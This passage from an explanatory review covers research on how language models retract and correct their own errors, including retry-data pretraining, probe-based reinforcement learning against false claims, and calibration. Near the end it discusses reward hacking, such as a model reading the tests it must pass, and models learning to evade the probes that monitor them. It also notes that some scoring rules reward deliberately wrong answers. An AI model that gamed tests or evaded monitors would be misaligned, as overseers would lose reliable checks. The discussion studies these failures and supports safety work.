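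Missed mistakes explain only part of why the gain was small. On one set of 4,096 problems of this length, the probe detected 473 of 667 premature steps. If every detection had led to a correct solution, accuracy would have risen by about 11.5 percentage points. But after each detection, the same model wrote a new sentence from the same position, so it could easily be wrong again, and the probe could miss the new mistake. Accuracy improved much more when a perfect detector replaced the probe.

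### Pretraining on retry data

The other remedy was to put mistakes and corrections into the training text. At the start of each step, the generator inserted a quantity that wasn't ready, followed by a special token that takes it back. With BACK standing for that token and the names simplified, a line of *retry data* looks like this:

Define school daypacks per film studio as BACK. Define messenger backpacks per film studio as W; so W = 13.

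The generator inserts a mistake with probability p, a second one in the same place with probability p², and so on. The average number of mistakes per correct step is therefore

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

At p = 0.2 there is one mistake for every four correct steps, and at p = 0.5 there is one for every correct step. Ye and colleagues trained a model from scratch at each error rate. All models were trained on the same amount of text, so those trained on more mistakes had fewer problems to learn from. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The average covers all the tests, including those with the question before the problem and those with it after. The last two columns give results for the longest problems with the question at the end.

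| Error rate p | Average | 23 operations | 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 91.8 | 77.7 | 84.0 |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 83.9 | 86.9 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 90.6 | 87.2 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| 0.4 | 96.4 | 90.6 | 94.8 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 93.6 | 93.9 |

The gain on problems with 23 operations is 16 points, compared with two from the probe and retries. Despite the many mistakes in its training data, the model trained at p = 0.2 took back fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. At p = 0.5, the average was between two and four. Apart from the steps taken back, solutions were as short as before.

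Suppose two quantities are ready and eight are not. At p = 0.5, each correct choice has a 25% probability in the training text, while each wrong one has about 6%. A model that favours the likeliest continuation will therefore usually choose a correct step, despite having trained on the mistakes. Excluding the wrong words from what the model learned to predict reduced the number of retries at p = 0.5 but barely changed the average accuracy, from 97.5% to 97.7%.

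It's less clear how much of the gain comes from corrections during the test. At p = 0.2, the model solved about 14 more out of every 100 problems with 23 operations, and it may have retracted up to 30 steps across those 100. That could be enough corrections to explain the gain. But retry data also shows which steps are not yet possible, which might help the model choose correctly the first time. Preventing the trained model from writing BACK would separate the two effects.

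### Light fine-tuning and cheap mistakes

Most developers start from an existing model and adapt it with *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, the adapted matrix is W + AB, where A and B are long, thin matrices. If W is 768 by 768, A is 768 by 8, and B is 8 by 768, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of the 589,824 in W.

Ye and colleagues applied LoRA to the model trained without mistakes, using retry data with p = 0.2. Average accuracy was 91.8% before and between 85.2% and 92.9% after, depending on the settings. Training all the weights on the same kind of data reached 96.9% but doubled the total amount of training. In these models, learning to correct errors took much larger changes than the tiny adjustment a probe needed to detect them. The researchers suggest that correction requires the model to revise its internal calculations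 and find another step.

Real solutions don't come with a program that can generate steps guaranteed to be wrong. The researchers therefore tried a simpler method: taking a quantity from later in a correct solution and inserting it too early, followed by BACK. Some of these inserted steps are valid, since the order of a solution can vary. The method still raised average accuracy to 95.5% at p = 0.1 and 95.1% at p = 0.2. At p = 0.5 accuracy fell to 74.6%, perhaps because the model had learned to take back too many valid steps. Inserting any unused quantity from the problem worked less well, reaching 93.5% at best.

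### From school problems to database queries

In *RetrySQL*, Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues (2025) tested the simple method on a practical task, turning questions in ordinary English into SQL, a language for querying databases. They trained OpenCoder, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 9,135 examples from the benchmark BIRD. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps for each query, and the researchers created the mistakes by inserting later steps too early.

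Before this training, a probe on OpenCoder's hidden states distinguished correct steps from misplaced ones with a balanced accuracy of 82% (the average of its accuracy on each kind). The researchers take this as evidence of a hidden ability to self-correct. But the mistakes were reshuffled sentences by GPT-4o, not OpenCoder's own errors. Such mistakes may be detectable from the text alone, for example when a step refers to a table that no earlier step has introduced.

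They then trained all of OpenCoder's weights on each version of the data. The table shows *execution accuracy*, the percentage of questions for which the model's query returned the right result when run on the database.

| Error rate | All 1,534 questions | Challenging questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 54.71 | 39.45 |
| 0.1 | 56.52 | 36.83 |
| 0.2 | 58.70 | 40.28 |
| 0.3 | 58.68 | 43.31 |
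| 0.4 | 56.79 | 34.62 |
| 0.5 | 57.56 | 37.79 |

Retry data improved overall results at every error rate, by up to four points, or about 61 questions. Unlike in the school problems, the gain didn't grow steadily with the error rate, and on the challenging questions, models trained at three of the five rates did worse than those trained without mistakes. Raczkowska and colleagues point out that challenging questions in BIRD don't always need long solutions. They measured variation by running each trained model five times, which doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

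LoRA did badly here too, with accuracies between 11.67% and 50.07%. But the comparison figure of 54.71% comes from training all the weights on data without mistakes, so LoRA may have been too weak to learn the task whether or not the data contained corrections.

Raczkowska and colleagues also found that the trained model gave its chosen tokens lower probabilities before the BACK token than after it. They interpret this as uncertainty about a mistake, followed by a confident correction. But the mistakes in the training data were random, so the model would be uncertain about them even if it had only learned to imitate the format. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the training was useful.

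### Recovery from planted errors

Ordinary models have not been trained on retry data of this kind, but they can correct some mistakes. The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 non-reasoning models Tsui tested on each of three tests, when an error is in the user's message and when the same error is in the model's reply.

| Test | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Same, with "Wait" added |
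|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Longer mathematical solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-14B recovered from 0.4%. The Qwen3 models also have a mode in which they reason before answering. Across the three tests, Qwen3-14B's average accuracy after an error in its reply was 11.7% in the ordinary mode and 84.3% in the reasoning mode. Both modes use the same weights, so the low figure can't be due to an inability to correct these errors.

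Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used Llama 3.1 405B to insert an error, and let the original model continue. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times as much for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5 instead and got an overtime rate of $15. Llama 3.3 70B then wrote that the problem gives 1.2, and corrected the rate to $12.

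The table shows the percentage of school word problems each model solved with no inserted error, with an error in its own opening, and with an error in another model's opening.

| Model | No error | Own opening | Another model's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
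| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

Among reasoning models, R1 recovered almost completely, but QwQ recovered much less often when a different model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that training tied QwQ's self-correction to its own writing style. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) also reports that a change of style can impair recovery, as a wrong statement can.

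The results are compatible with Tsui's, though the two papers differ in emphasis. Both show that many ordinary models can recover from an error in their own text but usually don't. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors, like Tsui's, may be unusually easy to spot.

A model can reach the correct final answer without correcting the error in its text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes explicit correction from *silent bypass*, in which the model gives the right answer as if the error weren't there. It found corrections in 27% of continuations after planted errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that reasoning models often give the right answer after reasoning that contains an error. Silver and colleagues scored only the final answer, so their figures may include silent bypasses. The difference matters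 to someone reading the solution because a silent bypass leaves the false statement uncorrected.

### Why training text may discourage corrections

Ye and colleagues suggest that models seldom correct themselves because their training text rarely shows anyone doing so. Writers delete the mistakes they notice, so readers see only the finished version. Later training may reinforce this pattern. Tsui argues that people who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, and that models trained on such answers pass the preference on when they generate training data for other models.

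A model might also build on its own mistakes because, in most training text, earlier sentences are good evidence about what comes next, even when they contain facts new to the model. If the model treats its own invented statement the same way, the statement becomes a premise for the rest of the reply.

Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" in several sets of training examples. In five sets of ordinary instructions and answers, the typical example contained none, and at least 95% contained no more than one. In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one set and 170 in the other. The difference in how often the texts correct mistakes is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest, because reasoning texts are much longer and "However" often introduces a contrast without correcting anything.

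A training experiment provides stronger evidence. Tsui used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, over 98% of which were not about mathematics. The model's blind spot for errors in its own reply shrank by an average of 76% across the three mathematical tests. On school word problems, accuracy after an error in the model's reply rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. But accuracy after the same error in a user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, so part of the reduction in the blind spot comes from the model doing worse when the error is in a user's message.

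This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues, who found LoRA inadequate. The results probably differ because Ye and colleagues' models had never been trained on corrections, while Llama had been trained on a vast range of ordinary text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) reports that the ability to recover from planted errors appears early in ordinary pretraining and improves steadily. OLMo-2-7B showed this ability on six tasks after training on 4 trillion tokens. Ordinary text must therefore contain enough for a model to learn something about correction, even if examples are rare. Light fine-tuning may then only need to make an existing ability more likely to appear.

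Training on mistakes and corrections doesn't always work, though. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning in which a fifth of the reasoning examples contained one to four artificial errors with corrections. Giving the corrections more weight in training didn't significantly improve the model's ability to recognise or correct errors. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), fine-tuning on checked corrections made a model better at predicting such corrections, but the model didn't reliably recover from errors more often. The trial was small, and the original model already solved 86% to 92% of the problems. The kind of mistake may also matter. The premature steps used by Ye and colleagues closely matched the mistakes their models made, and such a match is harder to arrange for a general model.

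### Reasoning steps and stored facts

Nearly all of these results concern reasoning steps. In Ye and colleagues' problems, the prompt contains everything needed to check a step. Eliza's overtime rate is also given in the prompt. The errors in RetrySQL are also steps in the wrong order. But to reject a wrong name such as Hillary Clinton, a model has to recall her birthplace from its weights.

Tsui provides a little evidence about factual errors. When a user's message contained Llama 3.1 8B's own uncorrected errors, the model caught about 14 of 130 factual errors and 6 of 138 mathematical ones. Qwen 2.5 7B caught about 4 of 76 factual errors. The factual and mathematical questions may have differed in difficulty, so these counts don't show that factual errors are easier to correct.

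Yang and Jia's fine-tuning, which taught models to reject wrong names, is more direct evidence that training can make models retract factual answers more often. But it didn't test retry data in pretraining, and the method for creating mistakes in school problems is hard to apply to facts. In a school problem, a program can list every quantity that can't be computed yet, but a useful factual mistake has to be one that the model is likely to make and knows enough to reject. If the model lacks that knowledge, training it to replace one name with another may only teach it to guess again.

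## Rewarding retractions and corrections with the model's own internal signals

When Ye and colleagues used a probe to trigger retries, accuracy barely rose. During training, a probe can also score a model's attempts to repair its errors. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, did this in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026). They trained Gemma 3 12B, a smaller version of the model that Kumaran and colleagues studied. The trained model left 58% fewer false claims in long factual answers when the probes ran alongside it, but most of that gain disappeared when they were switched off.

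The training method is *reinforcement learning*. The model makes several attempts at a task, a reward function scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. A program can check a sum with very little computation, but checking a claim about history takes a web search, and training needs millions of checks. Prasad and colleagues therefore had a large set of claims checked once, trained probes to predict the results, and used the probes' predictions as the reward.

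### Labels from a model with web search

The questions came from LongFact++, a collection of about 20,000 requests for long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Each prompt also asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, so that Gemma would give specific details. Gemma wrote four answers to each question. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then listed every claim that could be checked and searched the web for evidence. It checked each claim twice, and a claim kept its label only if the results agreed.

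This produced labels for about 5 million claims. Gemini found support for 65% of them, marked 23% as unsupported and left 12% undecided. Unsupported claims are those that sources contradict or that appear to be invented. The average answer contained 65 claims, of which 15 were unsupported.

Gemma then had to *maintain*, *retract* or *correct* each unsupported claim. The prompt presented the answer as a student's work and the claim as one that a grader had flagged as possibly false. Gemma corrected 48% of the claims, maintained 39% and retracted 13%. Gemini, again using web search, judged 69% of the retractions successful, but only 15% of the corrections.

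### Four probes

Prasad and colleagues used these labels to train four probes on Gemma's hidden states:

| Probe | What it reads | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Localization | Each token of the answer | Whether the token belongs to the same claim as the one before |
| Classification | The tokens of one claim | Whether the claim is unsupported |
| Correction | A proposed correction | Whether it fixes the error |
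| Retraction | A proposed retraction | Whether it takes back the right thing |

The localization probe is a small transformer with four layers. The other three are *attention probes*, which learn how much weight to give each token. In simplified form, with one set of weights:

a_t = e^(q·k_t) / Σ e^(q·k_s)

score = w · Σ a_t v_t

Here k_t and v_t are lists of numbers computed from the hidden state of token t, and the probe learns q and w. The weights a_t add up to one, so the probe takes a weighted average over the claim's tokens. It can give more weight to a date than to the word "the", for example. On new claims, the classification probe reached an AUROC of 0.94.

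These probes are more flexible than most of the linear probes in earlier experiments and were trained on far more examples. Prasad and colleagues don't compare them with a text-only classifier or with probes on another model's hidden states, so the 0.94 doesn't show that Gemma represents these errors as its own. Some kinds of claim, such as detailed references to academic papers, may be false so often that a classifier could detect the errors from the text alone. The probes can provide a useful reward even if they detect errors only in this way.

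### From a false reference to a correction

One of the trained model's test answers included the reference "Valiant, L. (1984). Machine learning. Springer." The computer scientist Leslie Valiant published no such book. Valiant's well-known work of 1984 is a paper called "A Theory of the Learnable". The system handles a claim like this in five steps:

1. The localization probe marks the reference as one claim.
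2. The classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is unsupported. The system flags the claim if this is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the model gets the question, its answer so far and the flagged claim. It reasons briefly, chooses to maintain, retract or correct, and writes a short continuation. It does this 32 times.
4. The most common choice wins, and a reward probe picks the best continuation of that kind.
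5. The system inserts the continuation after the claim, and the model goes on writing from there.

In this case, the model wrote that Valiant had no known book with that title, and that his main contributions had appeared in research papers during the 1980s. Gemini graded the error as fixed, although the correction doesn't name the paper.

### How the reward works

During training, the system doesn't pick one of the 32 attempts but gives a reward to each. For a correction, the reward is the correction probe's estimate of the probability that it fixes the error, kept between 0.1 and 0.95. For a retraction, it is

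0.65 × (p − λ)

where p is the retraction probe's estimate and p − λ is kept within the same limits. Retractions are easier to learn but less useful to a reader, so λ adjusts their reward to keep them at about 40% of the total. It starts at zero and changes after each round:

new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

If both probes give an estimate of 0.8 and λ is zero, a correction earns 0.80 and a retraction 0.52. If 60% of the attempts are retractions, λ rises by 0.04 and the same retraction earns 0.49.

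The original Gemma also checks the attempts. Unreadable attempts earn −0.2. Vague attempts earn nothing, and neither do decisions to maintain the claim, even if the claim is true. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same claim and makes attempts that score above it more likely. Each of the 360 training steps used 32 attempts at each of 1,024 flagged claims.

The published counts show the effect of λ. After 60 steps, the model resolved 53% of the errors that the probes had caught, almost entirely by retracting, and fixed fewer than 3%. After 360 steps, it resolved about the same share, 52%, but fixed about one error in six.

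### Why the reward probes read the original model

The reward probes don't read the hidden states of the model in training. They read those of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the text that the trained model has written. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later paper from Goodfire, explain why this matters. If r is the probe's score for a text, a small change to the model's weights can raise the expected score in two ways:

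change in expected score = E[r × ∇ log P(text)] + E[∇r]

E stands for an average over the texts the model writes, and ∇ for the effect of changing its weights. The first term makes high-scoring texts more likely. The second changes the hidden states so that the same text gets a higher score. If the probe reads the hidden states of a frozen copy, training doesn't change them, so the second term is zero and the model can raise its score only by writing something different.

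After training, the probes can read the trained model's hidden states directly, so there is no need to run two models. When Prasad and colleagues had the reward probes choose among 32 attempts, about 55% of the caught errors were resolved, whichever model's hidden states the probes used.

### Where the 58 percent comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 new questions. Gemini again listed and checked the claims.

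| Stage | Unsupported claims per answer | Reduction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, retractions and corrections inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
| After subtracting the errors resolved | 7.4 | 13 |

All three reductions are percentages of the original 17.5 claims. Only the first 10 points remain when someone uses the trained model alone. They are a side effect, since training rewarded short retractions and corrections, not the answers themselves.

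The 35 points come from leaving the retractions and corrections in the text while the model continues. Once the answer says that the Valiant book doesn't exist, the model is less likely to build on it. It may also become more careful about the next reference. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* suggests that it may be unclear whether a model should stick to facts, since people also ask it for fiction, and that the inserted text may make this clearer. Much of the effect doesn't depend on the training. Goodfire reports a 24.9% reduction for the original Gemma when its own retractions and corrections stay in the text.

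The last 13 points are a net figure. The trained model resolved about 3.1 errors per answer, but it also withdrew or changed about 0.9 true claims that the probes had flagged by mistake.

Comparing different versions of the system shows how much the training added. The first and third figures in this table are calculated from the published counts.

| Version | Overall reduction |
|---|---|
| Original Gemma, with probes and inserted text | 31% |
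| Gemma fine-tuned on examples, with probes and inserted text | 39% |
| Gemma after reinforcement learning, one attempt per flagged claim | 57% |
| The same, choosing among 32 attempts | 58% |
| Gemma after reinforcement learning, without probes | 10% |

So more than half of the reduction requires no training of Gemma, and reinforcement learning adds about 26 points. Choosing among 32 attempts adds very little. The fine-tuned version learned to imitate retractions and corrections from the probes' training data. It did not make fewer errors when it wrote on its own, but Prasad and colleagues evaluated it in only one run.

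### What happens to a hundred errors

Prasad and colleagues report that the probes caught 56% of the errors, and that the model fixed 22%, correctly retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. The last three figures are shares of the errors caught, not of all errors. For every 100 errors, the results are roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Errors |
|---|---|
| Not caught by the probes | 44 |
| Caught and fixed | 12 |
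| Caught and correctly retracted | 20 |
| Caught but mishandled | 24 |

The system therefore resolves about 32 of every 100 errors. It also changes about nine true claims in the same amount of text, which leaves a net gain of about 23. These figures are for answers with inserted text, where errors had already fallen from 17.5 to 9.6 per answer.

A faulty retraction can leave the reader worse off. One answer cited a paper on Soft Actor-Critic, a well-known learning algorithm, with the wrong conference and some wrong authors. The model then wrote that it didn't recognise any algorithm of that name. In another answer, the model invented the people involved in *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case, and its retraction cast doubt on the case itself. The final count treats each of these as one remaining error, although the retraction added a second false statement.

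### Self-grading, cost and side effects

Prasad and colleagues compared reward probes with Gemma's own written ratings as ways to choose among its attempts. They took 256 attempts by the original Gemma at each flagged claim and used a majority vote to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Among the attempts that took the winning action, they then chose the one that the probes scored highest or the one that Gemma rated highest on a scale of 1 to 10. A single attempt resolved 17% of the caught errors, compared with 22% when choosing by Gemma's ratings and 34% when choosing by the probes.

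Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's hidden states rank the attempts well but that Gemma can't put this ranking into words. As in Liu and colleagues' comparison of probes and answers, however, only the probes had been trained for the task, here on more than 600,000 graded attempts. In an earlier version of the project, using Gemma's own ratings as the reward made the model produce more false claims, but the researchers didn't repeat that experiment with the final method.

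The probes were also cheaper than Gemini. Computing their rewards for the first 300 training steps took 12.43 hours on 128 processors, at $2.40 per processor per hour, or about $3,800. Gemini would have had to grade 32,768 attempts per step, which would have cost $344,064 at $35 per thousand web searches, about 90 times as much.

This comparison leaves out the cost of the labels. Gemini checked about 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 attempts. At the same price per request, the labels would have cost about $58,000. With that full cost assigned to one training run, the probes are about six times cheaper, and their advantage grows with each reuse.

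The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it didn't reduce its errors by saying less. With retractions and corrections inserted, the number of claims fell to 59.1, but the share of unsupported claims fell much more, from 28% to 16%. Scores on ten standard tests stayed within a point of the original model's, except on the general knowledge exam MMLU, where the score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The mathematics results are less informative. The original model scored 23.3 on the MATH benchmark in this set-up, compared with 83.8 in Google's own report, so the set-up may have missed a real change in ability.

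Gemini also compared 999 pairs of answers and preferred the trained model's in 508. But these answers contained no inserted text, so the test doesn't measure how readable the full system's answers are. The full system inserts text about six times per answer. In about 3% of answers, an early mistake in an insertion made the rest of the answer go wrong. For example, a user asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, another real Supreme Court case. Partway through its answer, the model wrote that it wasn't familiar with the case, then alternated between describing the case and retracting what it had written.

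### What the model learned to do

In Yang and Jia's experiments, models had to retract wrong answers without prompting. Here, the model is told which claim to reconsider and that it may be false. The prompt also attributes the claim to a student, which probably helps, since Tsui found that models correct errors in a user's message more often than the same errors in their own replies.

The trained model doesn't decide whether the warning is justified. The original Gemma maintained about 37% of the true claims that the probes flagged by mistake, while the trained model maintained almost none. This follows from the reward, which gives nothing for maintaining a claim. This loses little, because the original Gemma also maintained 39% of unsupported claims, so its decisions seem to have depended little on whether a claim was true. But the model learned only what to write after a warning, so only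 the classification probe now separates true claims from false ones.

A false warning can produce odd results. One answer about contract law seems to have used an imaginary sculptor called Moreau as an example. When the probes flagged a sentence about Moreau, the model added that there was no known sculptor of that name.

The published examples also suggest that the model's corrections follow a formula. Prasad and colleagues print 20 randomly chosen cases, 12 of which are corrections. Ten of the 12 begin by stating that something doesn't exist or isn't on record, and most continue with a more general statement. This works well for invented books and studies, like the Valiant reference, but fails when the thing is real. One correction stated that there was no prominent early surgical instrument maker called Codman & Shurtleff, which was a real company in Boston. Another wrongly stated that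 the comedian Marc Maron had never published a book.

A further reason for caution is that Gemini labelled the claims, graded the attempts that trained the reward probes, and measured the final result. If Gemini tends to mark obscure but true claims as unsupported, the probes will learn to flag them, the model will learn to withdraw them, and Gemini's grading will count this as an improvement. Web search and repeated checks make such mistakes less likely. Prasad and colleagues also checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they don't report how often they agreed with Gemini's labels. Grading by people, or by an unrelated model with its own search tool, would be a stronger test.

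### The risk of satisfying the probe

A broader objection applies to any training that uses a probe as its target. Instead of making fewer errors, the model may learn to make errors that the probe misses, and developers would then lose a tool for finding the errors that remain. The online post *goodfire and training on interpretability* raises this objection to Goodfire's wider programme, arguing that optimising against any method of reading a model's internals eventually makes the method less reliable. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, which defends such research, describes a related fear that companies will adopt these techniques and damage the tools they need for safety audits.

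Prasad and colleagues reply that, in their set-up, learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probes. They point to the frozen copy and the checks that kept the text natural. The grades Gemini gave improved even though they were not directly part of the reward, and the probes still worked on the trained model. They add that this could change with more training.

In *Don't Fight Backprop*, a March 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief scientist Tom McGrath said that when they pushed the training further, the model became incoherent before the probe's signal failed. McGrath advised against using the technique on the most advanced models for now. Goodfire's Dan Balsam said they wouldn't currently recommend using it to make a model less deceptive.

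Using a frozen copy addresses the worry about hidden states well, but the model can still learn to write text that the probes overrate. One sign of this would be probe scores that rise faster than Gemini's grades, but Prasad and colleagues don't report the two side by side. The formulaic corrections may be a mild case of this overrating, although Gemini often accepted them too.

Later work supports using a frozen copy. Fel and colleagues used probes to discourage *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by reading the tests that its program has to pass. When training could directly adjust the hidden states that the probe read, the model cheated less, but the original probe became much less reliable. A newly trained linear probe could still detect the cheating. When training couldn't directly adjust the hidden states, the original probe remained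 largely reliable.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models quickly learned to satisfy a fixed probe without becoming less harmful, while continually updated probes improved their behaviour. This doesn't contradict Goodfire's result, because the fixed probe read the model being trained rather than a frozen copy. When Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy on the same problem, the model's behaviour was less harmful than with the updated probes, at the same level of general usefulness.

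A reward from internal signals can also fail because the signal did not predict success well enough from the start. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) describes a robot-control model for which choosing actions with higher internal scores did not make the robot succeed more often. The closest later work on false claims is *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), which rewards models that answer from retrieved documents and also keeps the scoring component frozen. No independent replication of the Gemma experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

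## Training models to state how sure they are

Prasad and colleagues used probes to decide which claims a model should reconsider. A model can also state how likely each of its answers is to be right. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire and Eternis, a developer of forecasting models, compares the probabilities one model stated with those a probe read from its hidden states. The probe's probabilities were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated ones. When the model stated a probability of 93%, its forecast came true only 70% of the time.

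### A forecaster and its probe

The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that Eternis trained further by reinforcement learning. It receives a question about a future event along with news articles, reasons in writing, and gives a short answer and a probability. Another language model checks the answer against what happened. In the main test, the forecaster answered each of 302 questions ten times.

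Sarfati and colleagues tried probes at all 36 layers and chose one at layer 21 that summarises how the numbers in the hidden states vary together across many tokens. Attention probes ranked the forecasts about as well but were overconfident. A probe that reads hidden states can therefore still be poorly calibrated, depending on its design.

The probe kept its advantage on news sources that differed from the training questions, although both methods did worse on Al Jazeera.

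| Questions | ECE of stated probability | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| Sky Sports | 0.089 | 0.064 |
| Al Jazeera | 0.178 | 0.140 |

On the main test, however, the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758). The stated probabilities were nearly accurate below 50% and too high above it. For example, forecasts stated at 75% came true 44% of the time. A table that converted 93% to 70% and 75% to 44% would correct much of this overconfidence without access to the hidden states, just as moving a threshold corrected the small model's logic answers in Villuri and colleagues' experiment.

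Sarfati and colleagues tested such a correction on mathematics problems, using a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained to state its confidence. The corrected confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked the answers better than any other measure, with an AUROC of 0.929 compared with 0.865.

The evidence for unspoken information is stronger in GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The probe beat the model's stated probabilities on AUROC (0.783 compared with 0.691) and ECE (0.102 compared with 0.255). It kept a clear lead in AUROC after the researchers removed responses whose reasoning already contained a probability. In the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe lowered ECE from 0.287 to 0.054, but after a similar check its lead in AUROC was small enough to be due to chance.

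The probe may detect little about the forecaster's reasoning. A probe could do well by detecting prompts that contain a likely answer, because the forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contained the eventual answer, compared with about 30% when they didn't. Probes at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76.

The stated probability also seems to be largely settled by then. When the researchers made a larger version of the forecaster answer immediately, 67% of its answers matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. Its confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90. As the researchers made the 8-billion-parameter model's sampling more random, its answers to the same question agreed less and less, but its average confidence stayed near 50%. Its accuracy was about 37%.

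### Why guessing pays

Overconfidence of this kind may result from how developers train and test models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues divide the explanation into two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that is well calibrated after pretraining will get such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

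The second part of the explanation is why models make errors instead of saying "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 20% chance of being right on each. It can expect 20 points if it guesses every time, and it gets none if it always says it doesn't know. Guessing never scores worse than declining to answer, however small the chance of being right.

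A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose that each test should state a threshold t and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

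Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. They argue that adding a few tests for false claims won't help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much of the overconfidence in real models comes from benchmarks that reward guessing.

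### Why an honest probability scores best

A threshold only tells a model when to answer. To reward an accurate probability, developers can use the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the stated confidence q. The first term is zero when q equals the true probability p and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by reporting p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24, while stating 90% gives 0.33. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

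A reward based only on this penalty would have a loophole. A model could give a deliberately absurd answer, state a confidence of zero, and avoid any penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. A right answer stated at 90% earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer at the same confidence earns −0.81. If the model states confidence q and the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². With an honest report, q equals p and the expected reward is p², which rises with p. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

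Some proper scoring rules can reward a model for being wrong on purpose. The logarithmic score, for example, penalises a right answer by −ln q and a wrong one by −ln(1 − q), where q is the model's stated confidence. If a right answer earns 1 before the penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being right and says so would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

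### Results with the combined reward

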